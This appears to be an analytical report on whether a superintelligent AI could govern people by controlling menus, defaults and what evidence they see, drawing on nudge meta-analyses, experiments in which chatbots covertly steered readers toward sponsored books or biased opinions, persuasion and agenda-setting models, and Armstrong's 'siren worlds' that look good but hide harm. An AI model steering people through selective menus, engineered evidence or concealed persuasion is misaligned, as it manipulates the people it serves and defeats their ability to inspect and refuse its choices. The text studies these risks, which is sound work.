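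Actual organ donations respond less to defaults. *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) still found a statistically significant advantage for presumed consent after controlling for other differences between countries. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses the hospital infrastructure needed to recover organs.

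Being on a donor register does seem to make donation more likely. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite New England records from 2010 to 2012 in which doctors recovered organs from medically suitable brain-dead patients 33 to 44 percentage points more often if the patient had registered. Registered people may also have more willing families, so registration may not account for the whole gap. A family might also give more weight to a signature than to a default their relative never noticed.

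### Average effects and unpublished studies

To combine studies of different choices, such as pensions and organ donation, researchers need a common scale. They usually use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. If *d* is 0.43 and the outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person in the nudged group scores higher than about two thirds of the other group. Yes-or-no answers must first be converted to this scale. A standard conversion gives about 0.86 for Johnson and Goldstein's 82 percent against 42 percent.

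That is a little above average for defaults. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out with opt-in, covering 73,675 people, and found an average *d* of 0.68, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. Results varied widely. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 comparisons, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite of the intended effect in two. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and better when people took them as advice or as the existing state of affairs. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found, across four experiments and a pooled analysis, that defaults helped most when people had to decide quickly, and little or not at all when they had longer. This gives some support to Mitchell's point about reflection.

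The estimate for nudges in general started lower and has fallen a long way. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 450 effects from over 200 studies, with more than two million participants, and found an average effect size of 0.43. But publication bias can inflate such averages, because researchers who find no effect may not write up the result, and journals may reject it if they do. If twenty teams test a reminder letter that has no effect, one of them will probably get an impressive result by luck, and if only that result is published, readers will conclude that the letter works. Small studies make the bias worse, because a weak effect reaches statistical significance in a small sample only when chance has exaggerated it.

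Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias. The estimate fell from 0.43 to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. They found evidence against any average effect for nudges that supply information or help people carry out their intentions. For changes to the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, the evidence was inconclusive, with an estimate of 0.12 and a plausible range from zero to 0.43. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, were similarly sceptical but made an exception for defaults.

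The title of Maier and colleagues' paper overstates their result. They report that effects differ between studies and that some nudges may work even if the average is zero. Replication Index's blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) develops this objection. About 91 percent of the estimates collected are positive. The models that put the true average near zero assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. That would mean roughly as many nudges backfire as succeed, and the missing failures must have gone unpublished. But the true effects might instead be lopsided, with many close to zero, a few large, and hardly any negative. The published estimates are consistent with either assumption. Even in the models that put the average near zero, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect between 0.26 and 0.44.

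Some of the variation in effect size comes from the scale used to measure it. The largest effect in the collection, a *d* of 3.08, comes from a real cafeteria where diners ate more on days when the staff served bigger portions. Many diners cleared their plates and so had identical scores, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated *d*. Measured by calories over the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. Replication Index also doubts that a bigger portion is a nudge. Under this report's definitions, a bigger portion changes the option set.

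Complete records of government trials avoid the problem of missing studies. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) used the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research to public services. They compared 126 randomised trials from these records, covering 23 million people, with trials from academic journals. Nudges in the journal trials raised take-up of what they promoted by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 in the government trials. The typical nudge reached 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap in effects to selective publication made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves.

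The 1.4 points come from letters, emails, reminders and simpler forms. DellaVigna and Linos left out the only trial that changed a default, and they note that government units can rarely change one. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the large effects of defaults, though it is good evidence that most such letters do little. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) is broader still, covering financial incentives as well as nudges. Across 6,327 trials, it puts the average effect at 0.17 before correction for publication bias and 0.06 after.

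DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the results, which bears on premise 3. The median forecast for the government trials was 4 points, nearly three times the actual effect. Professional nudge designers came close with 1.95 points, but this is a modest success because they were predicting an average over many trials. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research showing that choice architects often misjudge what a particular default will do. People who could rank every layout of a counter correctly, as Carolyn can, may be rarer than the story makes them seem.

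### When an AI presents the options

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 frequent e-book readers and let each pick one book to keep from a real catalogue. A random fifth of the books secretly counted as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models from late 2025.

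| How the books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

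The last column gives the average share of correct answers when participants named the books they thought the system had favoured. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Order alone had very little effect, as readers who saw sponsored books at the top of a search page chose them at a rate statistically indistinguishable from chance. The large effects came from conversation, where the chatbot could tailor its descriptions and comparisons of the books to what the reader had just told it. The warning and the labels reduced the effect of conversation by less than six points, a difference that could be due to chance. All five models performed about equally well.

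The chatbot instructed to hide its purpose was noticed less often, but it was also a third less successful than the openly persuasive one. An architect who wants to avoid detection may therefore have to accept less influence, at least with models like these, though a more capable model might lose less. Inattention explained most of the failure to notice bias. Only 22 percent of readers who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any, and those who did could usually name the favoured books.

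The readers may not have cared much about the choice. More than 60 percent in every group accepted one dollar in place of the book. Persuaded readers kept their books about as often as other readers, and when the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points among persuaded readers and about 1 point among those who had used the search page. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion produced real conviction. It may also mean that readers who like two novels about equally are content with either.

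People choosing job candidates probably care more. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on bias in workplace AI, describes another team's experiment in which people received recommendations from a racially biased AI. All of them were formally free to pick someone else, but they followed the AI's preferences up to 90 percent of the time. People working without the AI chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. The 90 percent figure is a maximum, given without an average.

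Short writing suggestions can shift people's opinions. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), 2,582 people wrote about public controversies, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and some of them received completions slanted to one side. In a survey afterwards, those who had used the assistant had moved towards its position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, which warnings did not meaningfully reduce. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), reports that most participants did not notice the slant. Whether the change in opinion lasts is a separate question.

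People do not always resist an influence they know about. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 others judge the writers from the text alone. With help, writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions, yet still preferred the assisted text when the researchers pointed the distortions out. Models that the researchers then trained on the writers' responses reduced the unwelcome distortions, but users accepted the resulting text less often. The writers themselves chose between the two paragraphs, and the more polished one carried opinions slightly different from their own.

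*Reactive Writers* (2026) gives a likely reason, based on the logs of 1,291 sessions and 19 interviews in which people watched replays of their own sessions. Writers using an opinionated AI assistant moved from searching their memories for ideas to judging and elaborating the ideas on the screen. They could still type anything, but the options they seriously considered were increasingly the ones the AI had suggested.

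### What the averages leave open

Humans who design choices have the most influence when a single form settles the matter, the people choosing lack firm views, and nothing later prompts them to reconsider. Their letters and reminders typically change take-up by a percentage point or two. An average effect measures what happens when everyone receives the same treatment, so we can't infer from these small effects that a superintelligence could do little, or from the chatbot results that it could do almost anything.

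In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, 42 percent of people consented to be organ donors on an opt-in form, and 82 percent of a different group consented on an opt-out form. An official who uses one form for everybody can therefore move consent by 40 points. Now suppose that each person has a definite answer to each form and that an AI knows both answers. Let *q* be the percentage who would consent on both forms. It can be no higher than 42, the total who consent under opt-in, and no lower than 24, because 42 and 82 add up to 124, so at least 24 percent of people must be counted twice. To get as many donors as possible, the AI would show each person whichever form gets a yes, and 124 − *q* percent would consent. To get as few as possible, it would do the reverse, and only *q* percent would consent. The AI can therefore move consent by 124 − 2*q* points, which is between 40 and 76. The experiment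 can't narrow that range because nobody saw both forms.

The case of a zero average is more striking. As with the two layouts that each sold carrots to 60 pupils, equal totals can hide different people. If two forms each get 50 percent consent, but from exactly opposite halves, an AI that knows who is who can obtain any result from 0 to 100 percent. If the same people say yes both times, it can change nothing. Trials that compare group totals cannot distinguish these cases, since nobody can answer the same question for the first time twice. (The variation between studies that Maier and colleagues found is no substitute, because it is variation between settings and interventions and need not reflect differences between people.)

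There are reasons to expect some gain from tailoring. DellaVigna and Linos regard their 1.4 points as a likely lower bound, partly because it averages over every version the units tried, and an agency can adopt the best one. Someone who can find the best version for each person should do better still. The bookshop chatbots, which could adapt what they said to each reader, did far better than a fixed order of books, though Salvi and colleagues did not isolate how much of the difference came from adapting.

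Other evidence suggests that nudges have limits. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours, but not on whether the designer discloses it. An AI tailoring its nudges would then have plenty of influence over a reader hesitating between two novels, and little over someone who has decided never to eat meat. But people want many incompatible things, so a system that knows all of someone's existing wishes could often choose which one they act on.

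Most of these experiments also concern small choices that people make within minutes, and the results on decision time suggest that influence weakens when people can think for longer. People faced with an employer's form or a cafeteria counter can use that extra time to think on their own. A superintelligence could be present throughout, answering questions and suggesting what to consider next, and no experiment described here has measured how much time to think weakens influence under those conditions.

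## Control through the menu, the default and true information

Many of the people in the experiments on defaults and chatbots were choosing quickly, or choosing between things they cared little about. Economists and political scientists have also modeled people who are rational, know what they want, believe nothing false and can always refuse. Nobody lies to the people in these models, but a choice architect who can predict them still gets a good deal of what it wants. The models are simple enough to calculate how much.

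On the whole, they support premise 3, which holds that an AI selects the outcome if it reliably predicts the effects of what it decides. However, the right to refuse limits what the AI can select.

### Three options out of ten

Suppose a person has ten ways to spend a weekend and ranks them from 1, the best, to 10, the worst. An AI knows the ranking and mentions only three. The person picks the best of the three. If the AI wants them to take number 7, it mentions 7 along with two worse options, say 9 and 10.

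Suppose there are *n* options and the AI shows *k* of them. To get the person to choose the option they rank *r*th, the AI has to show it alongside *k* − 1 options they like less. There are *n* − *r* such options, so this works whenever *n* − *r* is at least *k* − 1. The AI can therefore get the person to choose any of their top *n* − *k* + 1 options. If it shows 3 of 10, it can get them to choose any of their top 8, but not the 9th or 10th, because every menu of three includes something better. This holds whatever the AI's goals are, as long as it knows the ranking and controls the list.

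If the menu is drawn at random, 36 of the 120 possible menus of three contain the person's favourite, which is 30 percent. Another 28 have the second-ranked option as their best, and only one has number 8 as its best. On average, the best option on a random menu ranks between second and third. An AI that knows the person's ranking can give them number 8 every time, and the menu would not look odd, because chance could have drawn it too.

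| Options shown, out of 10 | Outcomes the AI can obtain | Chance that a random menu contains the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 9 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 30% |
| 5 | 6 | 50% |
| 9 | 2 | 90% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |

Longer menus help less when there are many options to begin with. If there are a million, an AI that shows a hundred of them can still bring about any of 999,901 outcomes, all but the 99 the person likes least. A hundred options would feel like plenty to the person choosing. Most real choices have closer to a million options than ten, so someone or something has to leave nearly all of them out.

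The right to refuse takes away some of this power. Suppose the person would rather stay at home than do anything ranked below fifth. The AI can then bring about six outcomes instead of eight. It can get the person to choose any of the top five options, or keep them at home by showing three of the bottom five. The person can avoid the bad options by refusing, but they still can't choose a good one that they never heard about.

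Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, made an informal version of this point in an essay that Boing Boing picked up in 2016. Harris, who is also a practising magician, compares product designers to conjurors who offer the audience a choice but arrange the menu "so that they win, no matter what you choose" (quoted in InsideHook's *A Former Google Design Ethicist on Tech Taking Over Minds*). This is a slightly different power, because it doesn't require predicting the choice. A designer who knows nothing about the person's ranking can offer three options that all suit the designer, and the outcome will be one of those three. Knowing the ranking lets the designer narrow the outcome to exactly one.

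### The offer and the cost of refusing it

A person who refuses everything on a menu gets the default, and a proposer can use that. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) considers local referendums on matters such as school budgets. Officials propose one spending figure, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a level already set by law, perhaps last year's figure or zero. Romer and Rosenthal call whoever makes the proposal the agenda setter, and they assume that the setter knows what the voters want.

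Suppose a single voter's ideal budget is 5 and the setter's is 9. The voter accepts any proposal that is no further from 5 than the default is. If the default is 4, the voter will accept anything from 4 to 6, so the setter proposes 6. If the default is 0, the voter will accept anything from 0 to 10, so the setter proposes 9 and the voter accepts it.

| Default | Proposals the voter accepts | Result |
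|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 only | 5 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 (the setter leaves it alone) |

For any default *d* between 1 and 5, the result is 10 − *d*, so the worse the default is for the voter, the more the setter gets. With a default of 4, the voter ends up as far from their ideal as if they had refused, and the setter gets the whole gain from the proposal. Opt-out forms mostly influence people who are inattentive or unsure, but this default works on someone who reads the ballot carefully and votes in their own interest.

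Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may do better if officials can impose a moderate tax without asking them, because the officials then can't threaten them with closed schools. They also conclude that a highway department that wants to spend as much as it can will get a bigger bridge approved when the old bridge is worse, although under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

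Oregon later provided a partial test. Until 1987, many of its school districts faced a low or zero budget if voters rejected a proposal. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

The model makes strong assumptions: the setter doesn't control the default, knows the voters' preferences and makes a single offer. Rosenthal (2012) writes in *The Setter Model* that it "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". A superintelligence might well control the default too, in which case it could choose 0 and then propose 9. But it could have nearly as much power without controlling the default, because its power depends on how poor the default looks beside the offer. If an AI can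 cure most diseases, a town that refuses its terms keeps the medicine it already had, and almost any terms would be better than that.

This result depends on the setter making only one offer. If the voter can turn down 9 and then get a better offer, it makes sense to hold out. An AI that cares about people would find it hard to leave them at 0, and people who knew this could refuse until it offered them 5. In that respect, benevolence weakens the AI's bargaining position. Requiring the AI to defer to people by treating every refusal as final could restore that position, because each offer would then be take-it-or-leave-it and a person couldn't hold out for 5.

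Groups are more vulnerable, because a setter can lead them through a series of votes to an outcome they would all have rejected at the start. Suppose three voters have 4 dollars each and decide by majority. A setter that starts with nothing proposes to give the voters 5, 5 and 0 and keep 2. The first two vote yes. It then proposes 0, 6 and 1, keeping 5, and the last two vote yes. Finally it proposes 1, 0 and 2, keeping 9, and the first and third vote yes. All three voters now have less than the 4 dollars they started with, although a majority approved every step.

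These voters were short-sighted, but voters who can see where the votes are heading are vulnerable too. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove that the setter still gets its favourite outcome, whatever the initial default was. In their model, the setter can fit each proposal to whatever the last vote left in place but can't bind itself to later proposals. The result needs a condition on preferences that holds in problems of dividing money and in many others with a rich range of policies. A good default therefore protects a legislature much less than it protected the single voter in the table. A single person with steady preferences is safe from this manoeuvre, because they only accept proposals that are at least as good for them as what they have.

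### A rival proposer

Suppose a second proposer, whose ideal is 2, can also make an offer, and the voter chooses among the two offers and the default, 0, taking whichever is closest to their own ideal, 5. If the original setter still asks for 9, the rival can offer 2 and win, since 2 is 3 away from the voter's ideal and 9 is 4 away. The setter would do better to offer 7.9, the rival would answer with 2.2, and so on until both offer 5. Neither can then gain by changing its offer, because the voter would take the other's 5. The voter gets their ideal, and the default no longer makes any difference.

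This works because the two proposers' ideals lie on opposite sides of the voter's. If the setter's ideal is 9 and the rival's is 8, the rival offers 8 and the voter takes it. The setter could win by offering 7.9, but it prefers 8, so it lets the rival win. When both proposers are on the same side, the voter gets whichever proposer's ideal is closer to their own.

Rivalry also works less well when the proposers are unsure what the chooser wants. In final-offer arbitration, two sides in a dispute each name a settlement and the arbitrator has to pick one of them. This is meant to make the sides converge on what they expect the arbitrator to think fair. In the model in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, each side knows only the probabilities of what the arbitrator will think, and for most common probability distributions their offers stay two or more standard deviations apart.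 If two proposers expected a voter's ideal to be 5, with a standard deviation of 1, they would offer 4 and 6, or positions still further apart. Better knowledge of the chooser therefore lets a lone proposer exploit them, but when two opposed proposers compete, it pushes both offers closer to what the chooser wants.

Romer and Rosenthal ended their paper by asking whether competition for the setter's position would restore the middle voter's preferred outcome or leave some monopoly power in place. For superintelligence, the answer depends on whether several systems of comparable ability will exist and whether their aims will differ in useful ways.

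### The prosecutor's honest test

An architect can also leave the options and the default alone and choose what the person finds out. The best-known model is in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A judge must convict or acquit. She gets one point for a just verdict and none for an unjust one, so she convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing which tests to order and which witnesses to call. He must report the full result truthfully, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

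A judge knows that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and she convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. With no investigation, she acquits everyone. With a perfectly accurate test, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. A prosecutor who wants more convictions can get them with a less accurate test, one that gives a result of "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones (a false alarm rate of 3/7). The judge knows that half of the 60 defendants with that result are guilty, so she convicts all 60, even though she also knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

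No honest test can produce more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty on the evidence she has, and only 30 people are guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the odds are exactly even, but this assumption matters little. A prosecutor who doesn't trust her to do so can use a test that wrongly incriminates 29 innocent people instead of 30, and still get 59 convictions.

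The test gives the judge information, since she now never acquits a guilty person, but she is right no more often than before. Without the test she was right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent ones, which is again 70. The 30 guilty defendants who used to go free are now convicted, but so are 30 innocent ones. The prosecutor could have ordered a fully accurate test, which would have made the judge right about all 100 defendants.

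*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains that extra information never leaves people worse off if they can freely ignore or simplify it, because they can always act as though they had received less. Users of real AI tools can seldom do this, because the interface is fixed and their attention is limited. A patient who gets forty true warnings from an AI medical assistant can't easily pick out the two that matter, and may make a worse decision than with no warnings.

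The prosecutor doesn't even need forensic tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a plain recommendation can achieve whatever a signal can. The prosecutor could replace the tests with a procedure that produces a note reading "convict" or "acquit" with the same probabilities, and the judge would be right to follow it every time. An AI adviser whose advice is always rational to follow may still have chosen in advance how often people will do what it wants.

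### What the persuader has to know

The prosecutor's plan depends on knowing what the judge believes before she sees the evidence. Suppose he designs the test for a guilt rate of 30 percent, but the true rate, which the judge knows, is 20 percent. Out of 100 defendants, the test flags the 20 guilty ones and about 34 innocent ones. The chance of guilt after a bad result is then only 37 percent, so the judge acquits everybody, where the prosecutor had expected 60 convictions.

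*Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor in this position, who is new to the court and knows only that it convicts 40 percent of defendants. The rate of guilt could then be anywhere from 20 percent to almost 70. It is 20 percent if the 40 convicted of every hundred are each just as likely to be guilty as not and the rest are certainly innocent. It is almost 70 if the 40 are certainly guilty and the rest are each almost as likely to be guilty as not. A cautious prosecutor might design the test for the lowest rate, so that it flags all the guilty and only a quarter of the innocent. If the true rate turns out to be 30 percent, he gets an average of 47.5 convictions per hundred defendants, and the judge is right 82.5 times. Without the test she was right 70 times, and the whole improvement comes from his uncertainty about her.

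The setter's power works the same way. If the setter isn't sure whether the voter's ideal is 5 or 4.5, it has to either risk a refusal or ask for less than the most the voter might accept, which may leave the voter better off. An architect that predicts people more accurately doesn't have to leave them as much of this benefit.

The judge could counter this in two ways. Since the test leaves her at even odds, she gains from any other evidence, such as a witness the prosecutor didn't know about. In a footnote, Kamenica and Gentzkow also point out that a judge who could commit in advance to acquitting unless the proof is conclusive would force the prosecutor to order the accurate test, and she would then always be right. Both remedies assume that she understands the evidence and knows how the prosecutor designed the test. Someone who takes advice from a superintelligence might not know how it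 chose its evidence or how much it left out.

A judge who rules on many related cases may also learn something the persuader did not want to tell her. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study an AI that sees a string of yes-or-no facts and wants a person to guess "yes" as often as possible, while the person only wants to guess right. If the facts are independent of each other, the AI's best strategy gives the person no improvement on guessing alone. If the facts are connected, what the AI reveals to win one "yes" may give away something about the others. Even then, the person's expected score rises by at most half the gap between their score alone and a perfect score, so someone who would have been right 70 times in a hundred can reach at most 85. It follows that nobody improves by more than a factor of 3/2, and the example they constructed reaches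 about 1.26.

### A second persuader

If the defence can also order a test, it can cut convictions from 60 to 1 without proving anybody innocent. After the prosecutor's test, 60 defendants stand at even odds, with 30 of them guilty. The defence can order a test that conclusively identifies one of the guilty defendants and reveals nothing else about the rest. Of the remaining 59, 29 are guilty, which is just under even odds, so the judge acquits them all.

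The prosecutor would then want to reveal more about the 59, and the defence would reply. The defence gains by adding evidence whenever the judge would convict without being certain, and the prosecutor gains by adding it whenever she would acquit without being certain. So the contest settles only when nothing is left to reveal. This assumes that each side can investigate anything the other can. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can increase or reduce how much is revealed, and identifies the condition on the available evidence under which competing persuaders always reveal at least as much as colluding ones.

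Laboratory subjects behave roughly as the theory predicts. In Wu and Ye's (2021) experiment, *Competition in Persuasion*, lone persuaders used noisy evidence, and the people they were persuading followed their suggestions. Two competing persuaders, who took turns and showed their evidence publicly, revealed more in total than one did.

When the persuaders are AI systems, the outcome again depends on their aims. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a user, Alice, who talks to several AI systems whose aims all differ somewhat from hers. Each system's developer fixes in advance how it will converse. The paper's main condition is that some weighted mixture of the systems' aims, with no negative weights, comes close to Alice's own. Under that condition, if a perfectly aligned adviser could have led Alice to her best decision, she does about as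 well in every equilibrium as she would have with that adviser.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers each favour good treatment but also one drug company's products. If every relevant company has a system in the market, the biases cancel out, because a sale for one is a loss for the others. But if all the companies' systems favoured drugs over exercise, no mixture would cancel that shared bias, just as proposers at 8 and 9 could not bring a voter back to 5. They also tested whether good mixtures exist in practice. They gave a language model a hundred rewordings of one set of instructions and had each version judge a thousand ethical scenarios. The best mixture was considerably closer to the original than the best single version. But these versions differed more or less at random, and a bias common to all of them would have survived the mixing.

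### The same powers in good hands

The setter and the prosecutor want something different from what the person wants, whereas the argument about superintelligence assumes an AI that wants to help. An AI that took the person's ranking as its goal would put their favourite on the menu, propose 5 and order the accurate test. The person would get the same outcome as if they had all the options and all the facts. In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist decides what study to commission for a politician. If the lobbyist's aims follow the facts closely enough, the lobbyist does best by commissioning a study that reveals everything.

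An AI can be benevolent, though, without taking each person's ranking as its goal. Suppose 100 people each decide whether to get a vaccine. Thirty are at real risk from the disease, and each person gets vaccinated if they think their chance of being at risk is at least 50%. The AI wants to protect the whole town, including babies too young for the vaccine. With an accurate test, 30 people would get vaccinated. With a test that also gives 30 false alarms, 60 would, because half of the people who test positive are at risk. The AI chooses the second test, reports every result honestly and tells everyone the false alarm rate. Its aim is unselfish, but 30 people get a vaccine they would have turned down if they had known they weren't at real risk.

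A benevolent architect also has reasons to offer people real choices, though prediction removes some of those reasons. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a spreading wildfire. An AI scored the possible moves and blocked those that scored too far below the best, and the player picked from the rest. Players did about 30 percent better with this help than alone, and slightly better than the AI playing by itself, even though the AI was much better than unaided players. Straitouri and colleagues explain that a human might add something because people often see what the AI doesn't, as a doctor does when talking with a patient.

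They treat the number of moves left open as the "level of human agency". The weekend example suggests that this isn't quite right, because a person can get what they want most from two options that include their favourite, but not from nine that leave it out. The difference hardly matters in the wildfire game, where the player and the AI have the same goal. It would matter a great deal if they disagreed about what to save.

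People's wants can also collide. *Matching with Choice* (2025) asks which doctors a health system should offer to which patients when places are limited and nobody knows for certain whom each patient would prefer. Simply assigning patients to doctors, with no choice, does about as well as any fixed rule when things go as badly as they can. But it is brittle when the system has misjudged the patients' preferences, and in some conditions giving them a menu works better. A superintelligence that knew the preferences would lose that reason for offering the menu. It would also have to decide who gets the doctor whom everybody wants. (Even then it might not find the best arrangement. The menu problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.)

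The practical case for leaving choices to people rests partly on the architect's ignorance, so it weakens as the AI's predictions improve. Other reasons, such as that it is their life, don't depend on that ignorance.

### Options that only look good

All these models assume that the person can tell how good an option is once it is on offer, or at least knows the odds. Armstrong (2014) drops this assumption in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. He imagines an evil AI that may only design possible future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about, and show them to people for inspection. If people approve a world, its plan is carried out exactly as described. The AI controls only which worlds it shows, but Armstrong argues that this is enough to do harm. He expects the AI to design what he calls a siren world, which is irresistible to anyone who inspects it and horrible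 in ways the inspection doesn't reveal.

If siren worlds are possible, a search through every possible world for the one that people will like most can find them without an evil AI or anyone else intending it. Armstrong grants that truly good worlds might be more common than siren worlds, since hiding misery takes extra machinery. But the search picks whatever scores highest with the inspectors, and a world built entirely to impress them will beat one that is merely good. Armstrong calls these marketing worlds. He compares two superintelligences, one with a population of independent, happy people and the other with puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. If an outsider scores both on some measure of happiness, the one with the puppets will find it easier to get the top mark.

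A made-up example shows why the size of the search matters. Suppose options score from 0 to 10, evenly spread, and nearly all are as good as they look, but one in a million looks like an 11 and is terrible. Someone who takes the best-looking of a thousand random options has about one chance in a thousand of picking a terrible one. With ten million options, they will almost certainly pick a terrible one, because the pool contains about ten. The bigger search gains almost nothing in return, since the best of a thousand is already very close to 10. It would be much safer to pick at random from the options among the ten million that look like an 8 or better, because about two million would qualify and only about ten of those would be terrible.

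Armstrong recommends something like this, searching less and accepting a world that looks good enough, but he notes that good worlds may be very rare, and a thousand random worlds probably contain none worth living in. One suggestion is to search only among realistic futures, such as those that 25 yes-or-no decisions could produce. That gives about 33 million worlds, few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to turn up, as long as none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that is trying to win approval.

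One reader of the essay objected that the things people value usually come together. Anyone who asks for a very fast and efficient car will get an aerodynamic one without asking, and a society with few abortions will probably also have less poverty and fewer unwanted pregnancies. Armstrong replied that this fails at the extreme, because the world with the lowest possible abortion rate is one where nobody conceives, or where there are no humans. The reply seems right, though nobody knows how extreme a search has to be before these things stop coming together.

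Another reader thought Armstrong's remedy was too optimistic, because most AIs that people build with good intentions and slight mistakes might produce worlds that look excellent but are not. Bad worlds would then be common among those that pass inspection, and picking one of those at random would no longer be safe. In the numbers above, one in a million would become something like one in three.

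That worry comes closest to the case of a benevolent superintelligence. If the AI judges worlds by how good they are, it has no reason to look for sirens. But if its developers taught it what is good by rewarding whatever people approved of, it may be searching for approval without any ill will. People's right to refuse doesn't help much. The voter with a default of 4 could be sure of ending up no worse off than with 4, but people inspecting a siren world can refuse it only because of what they see. A better AI could look for hidden faults far more effectively than they can, but then its judgement of what counts as a fault would decide which worlds they got to approve.

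## Foreseen outcomes and decisions that still make a difference

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the agenda setter gets a voter whose ideal budget is 5 to accept a budget of 9, so the setter surely had more say over the budget than the voter did. Premise 4, that whoever selects outcomes governs, generalises from cases like this. But the setter wanted something the voter didn't. When an AI wants roughly what the person wants, it is less clear that selecting the outcome amounts to governing. The selection test and the dependence test also both need more careful treatment than their one-line definitions give them.

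### Two ways to give a person money

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines a very powerful AI that wants a certain person to have at least $1,000,000. From its knowledge of the person's mind and circumstances, it predicts that they will earn $999,750 if left alone. So it gives them $250 and does nothing more, and they earn the rest exactly as they would have anyway.

Two voices in the essay disagree about whether the person's effort made a difference. One calculates that the person made 99.975 percent of the money. The other says that if the person had slacked off and earned nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and handed over the whole million, so the effort didn't change the total. The first replies that the AI has left, so anyone who stops working with $250 ends up with $250.

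Both voices suppose less work, but the first keeps the gift fixed, while the second keeps the AI's policy fixed and lets the gift grow to match.

Now suppose another AI also wants the person to have at least $1,000,000, but gives them that amount whatever they earn. They earn $999,750 and finish with $1,999,750. This AI has given 4,000 times as much as the $250 AI, but the second voice says it has constrained the person less, because every dollar they earned added to their total. The first voice then asks about a third AI that gives the same $1,000,000 because it wants the person to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The second voice thinks this one constrains them as the $250 AI did.

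| The person earns | Total if the AI tops them up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives a flat $1,000,000 | Total if the AI wants exactly $1,999,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 | $1,999,750 |

Only the $999,750 row ever happens. In that row, the last two AIs make the same gift based on the same forecast and get the same total, so they differ only in rows that never happen.

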